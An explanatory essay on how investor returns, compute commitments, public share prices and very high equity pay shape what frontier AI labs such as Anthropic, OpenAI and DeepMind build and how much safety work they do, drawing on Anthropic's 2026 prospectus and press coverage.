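# How Money, Careers and Culture Shape the AI Industry and Its Safety Research

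## What does it mean to explain AI development by incentives?

An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one choice more attractive than another. Money is the obvious kind, but status, access to powerful people and job security are incentives too. Explaining AI development by incentives means tracing what companies build, and which dangers they study, back to the rewards offered to their investors, executives and engineers. Critics of the industry often argue this way, and so do many people inside it.

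Most of the argument concerns frontier labs, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is meant to reduce the harm they may cause. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

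Labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company. The shares usually vest over several years, so employees receive them in instalments and forfeit the rest if they leave. An engineer who has received only half her shares has a reason to stay even if she has stopped believing in the work, and a reason to want the company's value to rise.

### From DeepMind's first pitch to the stock market

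In 2010 there was very little money in building general AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London that year with a business plan to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that British investors were "quite confused". The founders took no salary, and their couple of million dollars was running out while their program still could not win a point at the video game Pong.

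Their first big investor, Peter Thiel, came through a network of people who expected superhuman AI. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for such people, and introduced him to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. millicosm's *Book Review* retells this story from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis. Hassabis prepared for a year and won Thiel over by talking about chess, according to Business Insider (2023).

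Readers of the biography disagree about how desperate DeepMind's early search for funding was. Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that nobody would fund DeepMind until Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, made a personal bet on it, and that Thiel himself thought the idea was crazy. *Book review*, another review of the biography, describes Thiel as comfortable with the bet because it was contrarian. In its account, the early funding was adequate, and money became tight only later, which led to the sale to Google in 2014.

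OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). In 2019 it announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and set up a "capped-profit" company to raise them. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, ahead of Google's rival Gemini, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded, "This is war" (Ahmed, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, 2026). In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns (SmartAsset, *OpenAI IPO Date*). In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share offering (AsiaOne, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

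Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it went public before OpenAI did. On 19 November 2026 it became the first publicly traded frontier AI company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### The chain from investors to research

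Explaining that history by incentives requires showing how investors' money affects which topics researchers choose. The usual explanation has several steps. Investors want a return, so the company sets priorities that promise one, then hires and pays people to suit those priorities. The staff's beliefs about what matters, which they brought with them or picked up at work, combine with the budget to determine which research gets done, including which safety problems get attention. Foundations and other outside funders come in at this last step.

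OpenAI's 2019 announcement is unusually direct evidence about the early steps. OpenAI said explicitly that it wanted investment capital and "startup-like equity" to attract employees. Sun's evidence about the final steps is an anecdote. A friend of hers, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, estimated that about half her cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI labs and had chosen dissertation topics likely to get them hired. This is one student's account of one department, but it is what one would expect to see if the labs' priorities influenced universities.

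A chain of causes can be much less reliable than any one of its links. If each of the four links between the five stages holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Influence also runs backwards along the chain. At the Singularity Summit, for example, shared beliefs led to the investor.

Three other terms come up often in these arguments. *Scarcity* is a real or perceived shortage of computing power, skilled people, or time to secure one's place. Stratechery's *Tech Philosophy and AI Opportunity* says that demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply and that AI researchers now earn more than professional athletes. It explains that researchers are paid this much because winning could be enormously profitable, their output can be roughly measured, and the work is the same at every company bidding for them. The shortage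 of time is more a matter of belief. Sun has met young workers who took lab jobs because they feared ending up in a "permanent underclass".

*Extraction* means taking value from people, data or nature without paying the full cost or sharing the gain. Calling something extraction is a contested accusation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the industry's use of minerals, water and electricity, and to its reliance on insecure data work in poorer countries while a few companies in richer countries capture the value.

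A *growth-oriented striver* is an ambitious person who measures success by fast growth in wealth, output or influence. The term describes a general type, not any particular person's psychology. A striver can be motivated by greed or idealism. Ahmed reported that Hassabis works a second shift from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m., which sounds like striving, but Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than 30 hours, is confident that his main motive is scientific discovery.

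### Did the job choose them or change them?

Suppose 100 people apply to a lab, 60 mainly for the money and 40 mainly for the mission. The lab hires 20. A year later, a survey finds that 80% of the staff are there mainly for the money, compared with 60% of applicants. What explains the difference?

Perhaps the recruiters preferred money-driven people, or the offer appealed more to them, and the lab hired 16 of them and only 4 of the others. This is a selection effect, in which the pattern arises from who joins or stays, without anyone changing their mind. Or perhaps the lab hired in proportion, 12 and 8, and a year of hearing colleagues talk about the share price changed the minds of 4 idealists. This is a socialisation effect, in which working at the lab changes what people believe. Selection can also happen when people leave, for example if 5 of the 8 idealists quit in disgust before the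 survey.

| What happened | Hired (money / mission) | At the survey (money / mission) | Share there for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab took more money-driven applicants | 16 / 4 | 16 / 4 | 80% |
| Four idealists changed their minds | 12 / 8 | 16 / 4 | 80% |
| Five idealists quit | 12 / 8 | 12 / 3 | 80% |

The survey alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A researcher would have to survey the same people on their first day and again a year later, and track who left. The difference matters because a lab that recruits more idealists gains little if working there then changes their views.

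The incentive may also have made no difference to what anyone did. All 20 hires might build the same model in the same way whatever their reasons for coming, and someone who names money as the main draw might have taken the job at half the pay. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that if DeepMind had failed he would have found a way to do the same work in academia. That is easy to say after succeeding, though he did work unpaid at the start.

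Claims about the industry's character rarely come with this sort of data. Talking Points Memo's *Can AI Even Devise Its Own Messaging Strategy* argues that the logic of venture investing "breeds a feral mentality and personality type". This is a claim that the industry shapes people's character, but the industry would look the same if venture capitalists simply preferred to fund people who were already brash.

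*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leans the other way. It says that some people in 2015 worried that such a system might be really difficult to control, and "None of them founded OpenAI." In its account, people who spoke seriously about the danger then met puzzled looks, so the ones who went on to lead labs were those who could convince themselves it would be fine. Yudkowsky and Soares had talked to many of these leaders beforehand, which gives their account some weight, but they have no comparison group, and they offer much of what they say about the leaders' psychology as a guess. They also explain who came to lead the labs mostly by belief, and much less by money.

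### When self-interest explains everything

An explanation by incentives is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it, and we then can't use it to predict what anyone will do. For example, someone might say that a lab hires more safety researchers to get good press, but also that it fires them to save money. They might dismiss a chief executive's warnings of catastrophe as hype, then explain his silence as a way to protect sales. They might also call an engineer greedy for taking a large salary and say that one who turns it down is after status.

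Status should surely count as an incentive, but including it makes it easier to explain any choice after the fact by finding a reward that fits. Specifying the reward, the person and the expected choice before looking at the evidence makes the explanation testable. For example, if unvested equity keeps people at a lab, departures should jump when the shares vest. If pay decides where researchers work, a lab that doubles its offers should draw researchers from its rivals.

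People in AI sometimes give up money for a stated belief, which is evidence against explaining their choices by money. Hassabis turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18 to pursue his scientific interests, according to the publisher's summary of Mallaby's biography. DeepMind later put some 200 million protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system in a free public database, although Hassabis thinks they would have been hugely valuable if kept private. Sun gives the example of Anthropic declining on principle to sell to Chinese companies when the market would favour selling.

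A sacrifice is stronger evidence the larger it is and the fewer people hear about it. The teenage refusal is the clearest of these examples because it could earn little public credit, but it concerns one unusual boy. The AlphaFold release brought DeepMind great prestige, and its parent company could afford it. A cynic could say that Anthropic's restriction wins it favor in Washington. The cynic may be right, but should then be able to name something Anthropic could have done that would have changed his mind.

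One person's real financial sacrifice is enough to disprove the claim that people in AI act only for money, but it doesn't disprove the claim that higher pay shifts, on average, who applies and what they work on. The second claim is about groups, so it can only be tested by comparing groups.

### Ideology and momentum

Incentives are not the only possible explanation for AI development. A Cambridge master's dissertation, *Sociotechnical Factors of Institutional Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), sets out four explanations for why Silicon Valley builds AI: AI extends the Valley's existing software business, fulfils a utopian vision of superhuman intelligence, saves on labour, or is a contagious investment story that needs constant new spending to keep going. All but the utopian explanation are broadly about incentives.

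The best-known ideological account comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that a bundle of futurist beliefs, which they label TESCREAL, drives the race to build general AI. The dissertation reasonably objects that this account leaves out profit and the possibility that people profess these beliefs to impress colleagues or attract funding. Like the lazy version of the greed story, the account can also be made to fit almost any behavior, because almost any act, including getting rich, can pass as a step towards a utopia tens of thousands of years away.

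Momentum accounts explain AI development mainly by the technology itself. Their strong form is technological determinism, which O'Neill and colleagues define as the idea that technological change is inevitable and bound to increase indefinitely. The dissertation borrows a milder version from the historian Thomas Hughes, in which a technology passes from invention through growth to a stage where it has gathered so much equipment, expertise and money that it is hard to stop. Hughes's momentum is partly made of incentives, since people with jobs and capital tied up in a system want it to continue. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* goes further and treats the inevitability of AI as a narrative that props up the industry's growth model.

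Whether or not determinism is true, believing it changes how people weigh the decision to join an AI lab. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the reasoning of an engineer who thinks superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. She believes her lab would build it without her, and that Google would build it if her lab closed, so her own choice barely changes the risk. Joining also brings a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps some fame. She therefore joins, as does everyone else who reasons this way. Sun heard milder versions of this argument from lab researchers, who usually also hoped they could make the product safer by being there.

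Yudkowsky and Soares think people rely too heavily on incentives to explain AI development. They put more weight on ordinary optimism, a culture that has got used to extreme risk, and people not quite believing their own warnings. O'Neill and colleagues focus less on psychology and blame an economy organised around growth, whose pressures of competition, profit and speed would affect even a lab leader with the best intentions. They may be right, but their claim is hard to test because every frontier lab operates in such an economy.

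The accounts predict different outcomes if pay and investment collapse. A pure incentive account predicts that most people would leave, an ideological one that the believers would carry on, and a determinist one that somebody would build the technology regardless. The early 2010s are the closest thing to a test, and the believers did carry on, working without salaries even while their program was losing at Pong. Belief explains the start of DeepMind better than money does. But computing at scale required money, and within a few years DeepMind had sold itself to Google and OpenAI had given up on doing without investors. The determinist account needs evidence that others would have built the same systems at about the same time without these founders, and neither company's history can provide it.

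## Why do leading AI companies have to keep growing?

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the year OpenAI stopped being purely a non-profit. "Obviously when you get [$1 billion] you have to generate a return," said Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as quoted by Contrary Research. Investors differ in how large a return they want and how soon. Venture capital funds, which specialise in young companies, want very large returns.

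### The arithmetic of a venture fund

A venture fund collects money from institutions such as pension funds and universities, buys shares in young companies, and typically has about ten years to sell the shares and return the money. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, $100 million in all, and wants $300 million back. Tripling the money over ten years requires a return of 11.6% a year, not much more than American shares have returned over the long run.

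Most young companies disappoint their investors. Say that 14 of the 20 return nothing and five return only the original $5 million each. The fund then has $25 million, so the last company has to return $275 million, 55 times what the fund invested in it. If the fund owns a tenth of that company, the company has to be worth $2.75 billion.

Now suppose a founder offers the fund a safer plan to grow slowly, make a steady profit and double the fund's money for certain. Twenty companies like that would return $200 million, which is $100 million short. A reckless plan that returns nothing 19 times out of 20, and 55 times the stake otherwise, returns 2.75 times the stake on average (55 ÷ 20). The fund prefers the reckless plan because it can lose only $5 million on each company, while its possible gain has no limit. The founder has only one company and may prefer the safer plan.

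The fund and the founder may also disagree about when to sell. If a buyer offers to acquire the eventual winner early, for ten times what the fund invested in it, the founder may be happy to accept. But the fund would finish with $75 million, less than it started with, so it has good reason to urge the founder to refuse and keep growing. The fund may also have no big winner at all. If each of its 20 companies has an independent 1 in 20 chance of becoming one, there is a 36% chance that none of them will (0.95 to the power of 20).

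Returns on this scale do happen in AI. The University of Michigan's early $20 million investment in OpenAI turned into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. At the same 100-fold return, a single $5 million investment would become $500 million, more than the whole $300 million target. But this is one famous success, and investors who lost everything on an AI start-up have less reason to publicise it.

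This arithmetic also gives funds a reason to pick founders who were already eager to grow, so a funded company's eagerness may predate the funding. OpenAI offers better evidence on whether money changes an organisation, because it worked first without investors and then with them. Etzioni thought its direction had become more corporate.

Late investors can't hope to make 55 times their money. Anthropic's private investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and 55 times that is about $53 trillion, nearly half of what the world produces in a year. Late investors need the company to grow because the price they paid already assumes it will. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private investments, calculated that the $965 billion price made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68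 billion a year at that pace. To justify the price, annual revenue would have to reach five to nearly seven times that level.

### Buying computers before the customers arrive

The second pressure comes from compute, or computing power. The best evidence on it is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October and amended in November, before selling shares to the public.

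Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains that $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could swap their loans for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of those loans, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

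Anthropic also has plenty of money. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its ordinary business roughly breaks even. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that it had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it took on $5 billion of short-term compute.

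Leading AI companies have to keep growing because of what they have promised to buy. Chips, buildings and electricity take a long time to arrive, so a lab has to order them before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A lab that orders too little turns customers away and trains weaker models than its rivals, but if it orders too much, it has to pay for computers that earn nothing.

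Anthropic's largest costs run for years, and Google and Amazon protect themselves by requiring it to pay the difference if it uses less than it promised. Its income, however, could fall in a month. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) points out that usage-based sales bring in 79% of Anthropic's revenue, and that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their use whenever a rival's model looks better.

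Press counts of these commitments range from about $450 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different things:

- About $450 billion covers cloud agreements only, over seven to ten years. Adding some $160 billion of leases on Google's chips through the chipmaker Broadcom brings the total above $600 billion, in the Wall Street Journal figures that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* relays.
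- $518 billion is the sum of deals with six partners in a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It includes the Broadcom leases, but also up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel at 90 days' notice. Anthropic has to pay about 80% of the total whatever happens.
- $542 billion to $567 billion is Fortune's count. It consists of $417 billion in agreements and another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.
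- $807 billion is MarketWatch's estimate from the October filing, which left the total blank. It mixes firm commitments with possible spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the contracts with seven named suppliers at $637 billion. Adding $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD and $150 billion of reserved capacity gives $807 billion, so MarketWatch probably did the same.
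- $895.4 billion is Anthropic's own total, from its amendment of 2 November. It covers purchase commitments and leases through 2045, and leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.
- $900.9 billion is the updated total from the amendment of 10 November.

The last two figures are the best to use because they come from Anthropic itself. They exceed the $637 billion in named contracts by roughly $260 billion. Much of the difference is probably long data centre leases, since the large cloud contracts end by 2036 but the total runs until 2045.

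Whether Anthropic has to grow depends more on when its payments fall due than on their total. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. About half of the $900.9 billion it owes in total falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That leaves roughly $117 billion a year to pay from October 2027 through 2030. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. At that ratio, paying $117 billion a year would require about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times the current pace.

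If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing now, at $68 billion a year, and its other costs stayed at about 45% of revenue, it would have about $37 billion a year for compute. That would be about $34 billion less than it needed in the first year and $80 billion less in each later year. The savings it had in June, plus the roughly $85 billion it expected from selling shares, would cover the gap until about the start of 2030. This is a rough calculation, and Anthropic could cancel some of its compute deals. But it suggests that the company could easily survive a bad year or two, though not a lasting halt in growth.

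One of Anthropic's contracts penalises slow growth. The company may cover its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if it misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest when Anthropic's revenue was already lower than required.

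### When anyone can see the price

A private company learns what investors think it is worth when it raises money, perhaps once or twice a year. After it goes public, its share price shows this continuously while the market is open, and it has to publish its results every quarter.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 19 November, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO*. The headline's $107.3 billion seems to combine the $81.3 billion of shares in the main sale with $26 billion that business partners such as Google and Nvidia paid privately. Another figure, $93.5 billion, excludes the partners' purchases but includes extra shares that the banks running the sale took up.

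The next day, Anthropic's shares fell 8.5%, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026). The drop was mostly part of a wider selloff in AI stocks. Nvidia fell about 6% in the same session and AMD more than 8%, because investors doubted that the industry's spending would pay off quickly enough, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

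A falling share price makes staff who own shares poorer and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, though it takes no cash out of the company. At $100 a share, a company that wants to raise $10 billion has to sell 100 million new shares. At $50, it has to sell 200 million, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the business. This matters a great deal for a company with Anthropic's bills, which may well need to raise money again.

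Public investors have little power to vote Anthropic's managers out, since the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But investors can sell their shares, which traded at about 40 times the company's sales over the past year. Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management said in Business Standard's *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* that this valuation "assumes years of rapid growth".

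The reaction to Anthropic's third quarter suggests how much growth these investors have come to expect. Revenue rose 47% in three months, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year if sustained. thezvi, who is optimistic about the company's finances, called a slightly lower early figure "not good growth", because revenue had more than doubled in each of the two previous quarters.

### Companies that depend less on AI revenue

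OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic. It is sharing the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. It has put off its own share sale until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, but the delay only partly protects it from market pressure. PitchBook expects investors to price OpenAI against the profit margins that Anthropic discloses, which would make those margins a target for OpenAI.

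Google and Meta are different because they can pay for AI out of advertising. Anthropic warned investors that some of its competitors for compute have "significantly greater financial resources than us", and that many own their data centres and design their own chips, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. If AI revenue stalled, Google and Meta would have wasted a lot of money but would still have their main businesses.

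Google and Meta are building advanced AI even though they don't need venture investors or struggle to pay their computing bills, so those pressures can't be the whole reason that companies race. The two companies may fear that somebody else's AI will replace their products, or their leaders may just want to build it, as Demis Hassabis did when there was hardly any money in it.

### Do the leaders have a choice?

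Anthropic's prospectus contains a blunter argument for speed. In thezvi's reading, the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to speed up research on better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without this. The company has already made some progress, with its AI model, Claude, writing 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

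Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could lose to rivals, and its spending suggests that it takes this risk seriously. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its compute spending went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude. The warning could still be partly routine, because companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic listed 88 risk factors.

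Sales figures give an AI lab reason to fear slowing down alone, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if every lab slowed down together. Grandhi noted that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A lab that released nothing for six months might therefore risk most of its income if its competitors kept releasing new models. If every lab slowed down, though, many customers would probably keep paying for the old models, because nobody would be offering anything better.

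In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details needed working through. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the chief executives' new position as safety over growth, even at a cost.

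In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in proposals for a slowdown because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own. But Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the danger substantially. He was also under pressure from his own staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives".

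In the September calls, four powerful men all said they would like to go slower, but none of them did. Taken at face value, this supports the view that growth is forced, but it is easy to say that everyone should slow down. The only step in Amodei's three-step plan that Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others was the first, giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei also specified that pacing did not mean halting training.

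Anthropic's business carried on much as before. On 26 October it announced a $63 billion deal to finance Broadcom equipment, and on 9 November it released two new versions of Claude. These decisions don't show whether its chief executive was unable to stop competing or was happy to continue.

Anthropic's earlier decisions are better evidence that its leaders have some choice. They chose to sign contracts worth almost 200 times the company's 2025 revenue. Chips were scarce and rivals were buying them, but the contracts were still a bet on enormous growth, and they are now a large part of why the company has to grow. Its leaders have also turned down money. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model earlier in 2026 because of the cybersecurity threat it posed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

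In August, Anthropic cut off customers who were breaking its rules, even though they had brought in about $2 billion, or 5% to 7% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Mint reports that these customers probably included rival labs training their models on Claude's answers. If so, cutting them off was also good for business.

A slowdown that covered every lab would not necessarily ruin Anthropic. It would still have bills to pay, but the company says it has more demand than it can serve, and it keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that serves customers. It could move computers from training new models to running existing ones, which would let revenue keep rising while capabilities rose more slowly. Getting every lab to agree would be harder, because competition law might not allow American companies to coordinate their pace, and Chinese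 labs could carry on anyway.

Investors did not seem frightened by the idea of a slowdown. Two months after Amodei's essay, they asked for seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale. Perhaps they thought caution would be good for the company, or just assumed the slowdown would never happen.

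## What does very high pay do to who joins and who stays?

A lab that has to keep growing must outbid its rivals for people who can improve its models. In 2025 OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, or some $6 billion across about 4,000 employees. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, reports a Wall Street Journal comparison with 18 other large technology companies. OpenAI's average was 34 times what those companies typically paid before going public, which implies a typical figure of about $44,000.

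In 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made nine-figure offers to a small number of senior AI researchers, and a few of the offers reached $1 billion, according to Jacobs. Salaries are much smaller. Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

### Why a small edge is worth so much

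The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can produce huge differences in income. This happens when customers won't accept several mediocre performers in place of an excellent one, and the excellent one can serve a bigger audience at little extra cost. A singer who is slightly better than her rivals can sell her recording to nearly everybody.

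An improvement to an AI model also reaches every customer at once. An engineer who raises Anthropic's annual revenue of $68 billion by 0.1% adds $68 million. The same percentage increase would add $68,000 at a company with annual revenue of $68 million.

An employer with no rival bidders can keep most of that money. Stratechery argues that tech companies used to be in this position, because Google had search, Apple had devices, and the company mattered more than any one engineer. Labs training general models all need the same work, so an engineer can take her skills to any of them. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest training projects, so few people have run one. Meta offered tens of millions of dollars a year to Ruoming Pang, who managed Apple's model team.

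Rosen and Edward Lazear gave another reason for unequal pay the same year, in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Employers often can't measure what each person contributes, but they can tell who did best, so they can pay by rank. A large prize at the top then draws effort from everyone who hopes to win it.

Suppose the winner of a promotion gets $1 million more than the loser, and an extra month of work raises an engineer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. That month raises her expected pay by $50,000. If luck matters more and the same month raises her chance only to 51%, her expected pay rises by only $10,000, and the employer would need a gap of $5 million to get the same effort.

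Tournament theory predicts wide gaps in pay where luck plays a large part in results, as it does in AI research. But the theory fits promotions inside a company better than it fits Meta's offers, which rewarded people for work they had already done elsewhere. Wide pay gaps also give colleagues a reason not to help each other.

TechRepublic reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said it would be unfair for someone to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick them. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its pay offers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

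### What Anthropic's staff own

Andrew Benson runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Before Anthropic went public, he estimated that its employees would hold $331 billion in options and stock units if the company were worth $2 trillion, or about $62 million for each of 5,300 people. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has worked long enough. The economist Noah Smith published Benson's breakdown in his newsletter, Noahpinion.

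At $2 trillion, each share would have been worth about $118, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*. Anthropic actually sold its shares at $83. Its filings list 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion stock units, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports. Multiplying the total of 2.8 billion by the share price gives the value of the whole pool:

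| Share price | Value of the pool | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|
| $118 (the $2 trillion estimate) | $331 billion | $62 million |
| $83 (offer price) | $232 billion | $44 million |
| $97.17 (first day's close, 19 November) | $272 billion | $51 million |
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | $207 billion | $39 million |
| $126 (close on 4 December) | $353 billion | $67 million |

The last two prices come from *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. The rise from the first to the second, over nine days, made the average employee about $28 million richer on paper.

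Very little of this was available as cash on the first day. The $44 million per employee at the offer price falls by about $1 million because staff pay an average of $2.91 to turn each option into a share. None of the stock units had vested, so they are excluded too. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that $73 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains on options had vested by the end of September. Applying that proportion to the options leaves about $16 million per employee.

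Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. If that meant 10% of what had vested, the average employee could sell $1.6 million of shares and keep about $800,000 if half went to tax. They can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

This calculation leaves out shares that staff already owned outright, and it doesn't adjust for the options held by former employees. It also leaves out earlier sales. In April 2026, Anthropic bought back $4.66 billion of shares from current and former employees and other holders at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

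How much employees hold also depends heavily on when they joined, which the average doesn't show. Benson estimated that, at the $2 trillion valuation, people hired in 2024 hold $200 million to $300 million each, while the roughly 3,000 hired in 2026 hold $10 million to $20 million each. By these estimates, a typical 2024 hire holds at least ten times as much as a typical 2026 hire, although Amodei objected to a tenfold gap between equals.

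Some of that gap is a reward for joining when the shares might have become worthless, but little of it reflects superstar talent. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage calendars and expense claims, and promised equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Benson thinks early junior staff should end up richer than senior people who joined just before the offering.

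The total number of shares is solid data, but Benson's split comes from a model because the prospectus doesn't say how much each employee holds. Hill estimates that about 5,100 employees have more than $1 million in equity. Sacra, a research firm, estimates about 2,800, including former staff, but it counts only vested equity and assumes a lower valuation.

### Did Meta's money move people?

Meta's offers tested whether pay decides where researchers work. The company hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and reportedly at least two engineers from Anthropic. The share of offers accepted would be a better measure of how well the money worked than the share of OpenAI's staff who left, about half a percent, because Meta wasn't trying to hire all of them. If Meta made 25 offers to OpenAI's staff, money worked extremely well, but if it made 200,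 money mostly failed.

Public knowledge of the refusals comes mainly from the chief executives who benefited from them. Amodei said several of his employees turned Meta down and "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Sam Altman said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. But OpenAI also paid one-time retention bonuses that August, some of them worth millions, so it probably didn't want to rely on loyalty alone.

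Refusing Meta may also have been the better-paid choice. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 let staff buy shares at an average of 52 cents. An early engineer who left with a million of these options unvested would have given up about $82 million at the offer price. She couldn't have known that figure in mid-2025, but if she believed in Anthropic, she had both a financial and a moral reason to stay, and we can't tell from her refusal which one mattered.

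Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Researchers also cited motives besides pay, such as access to computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

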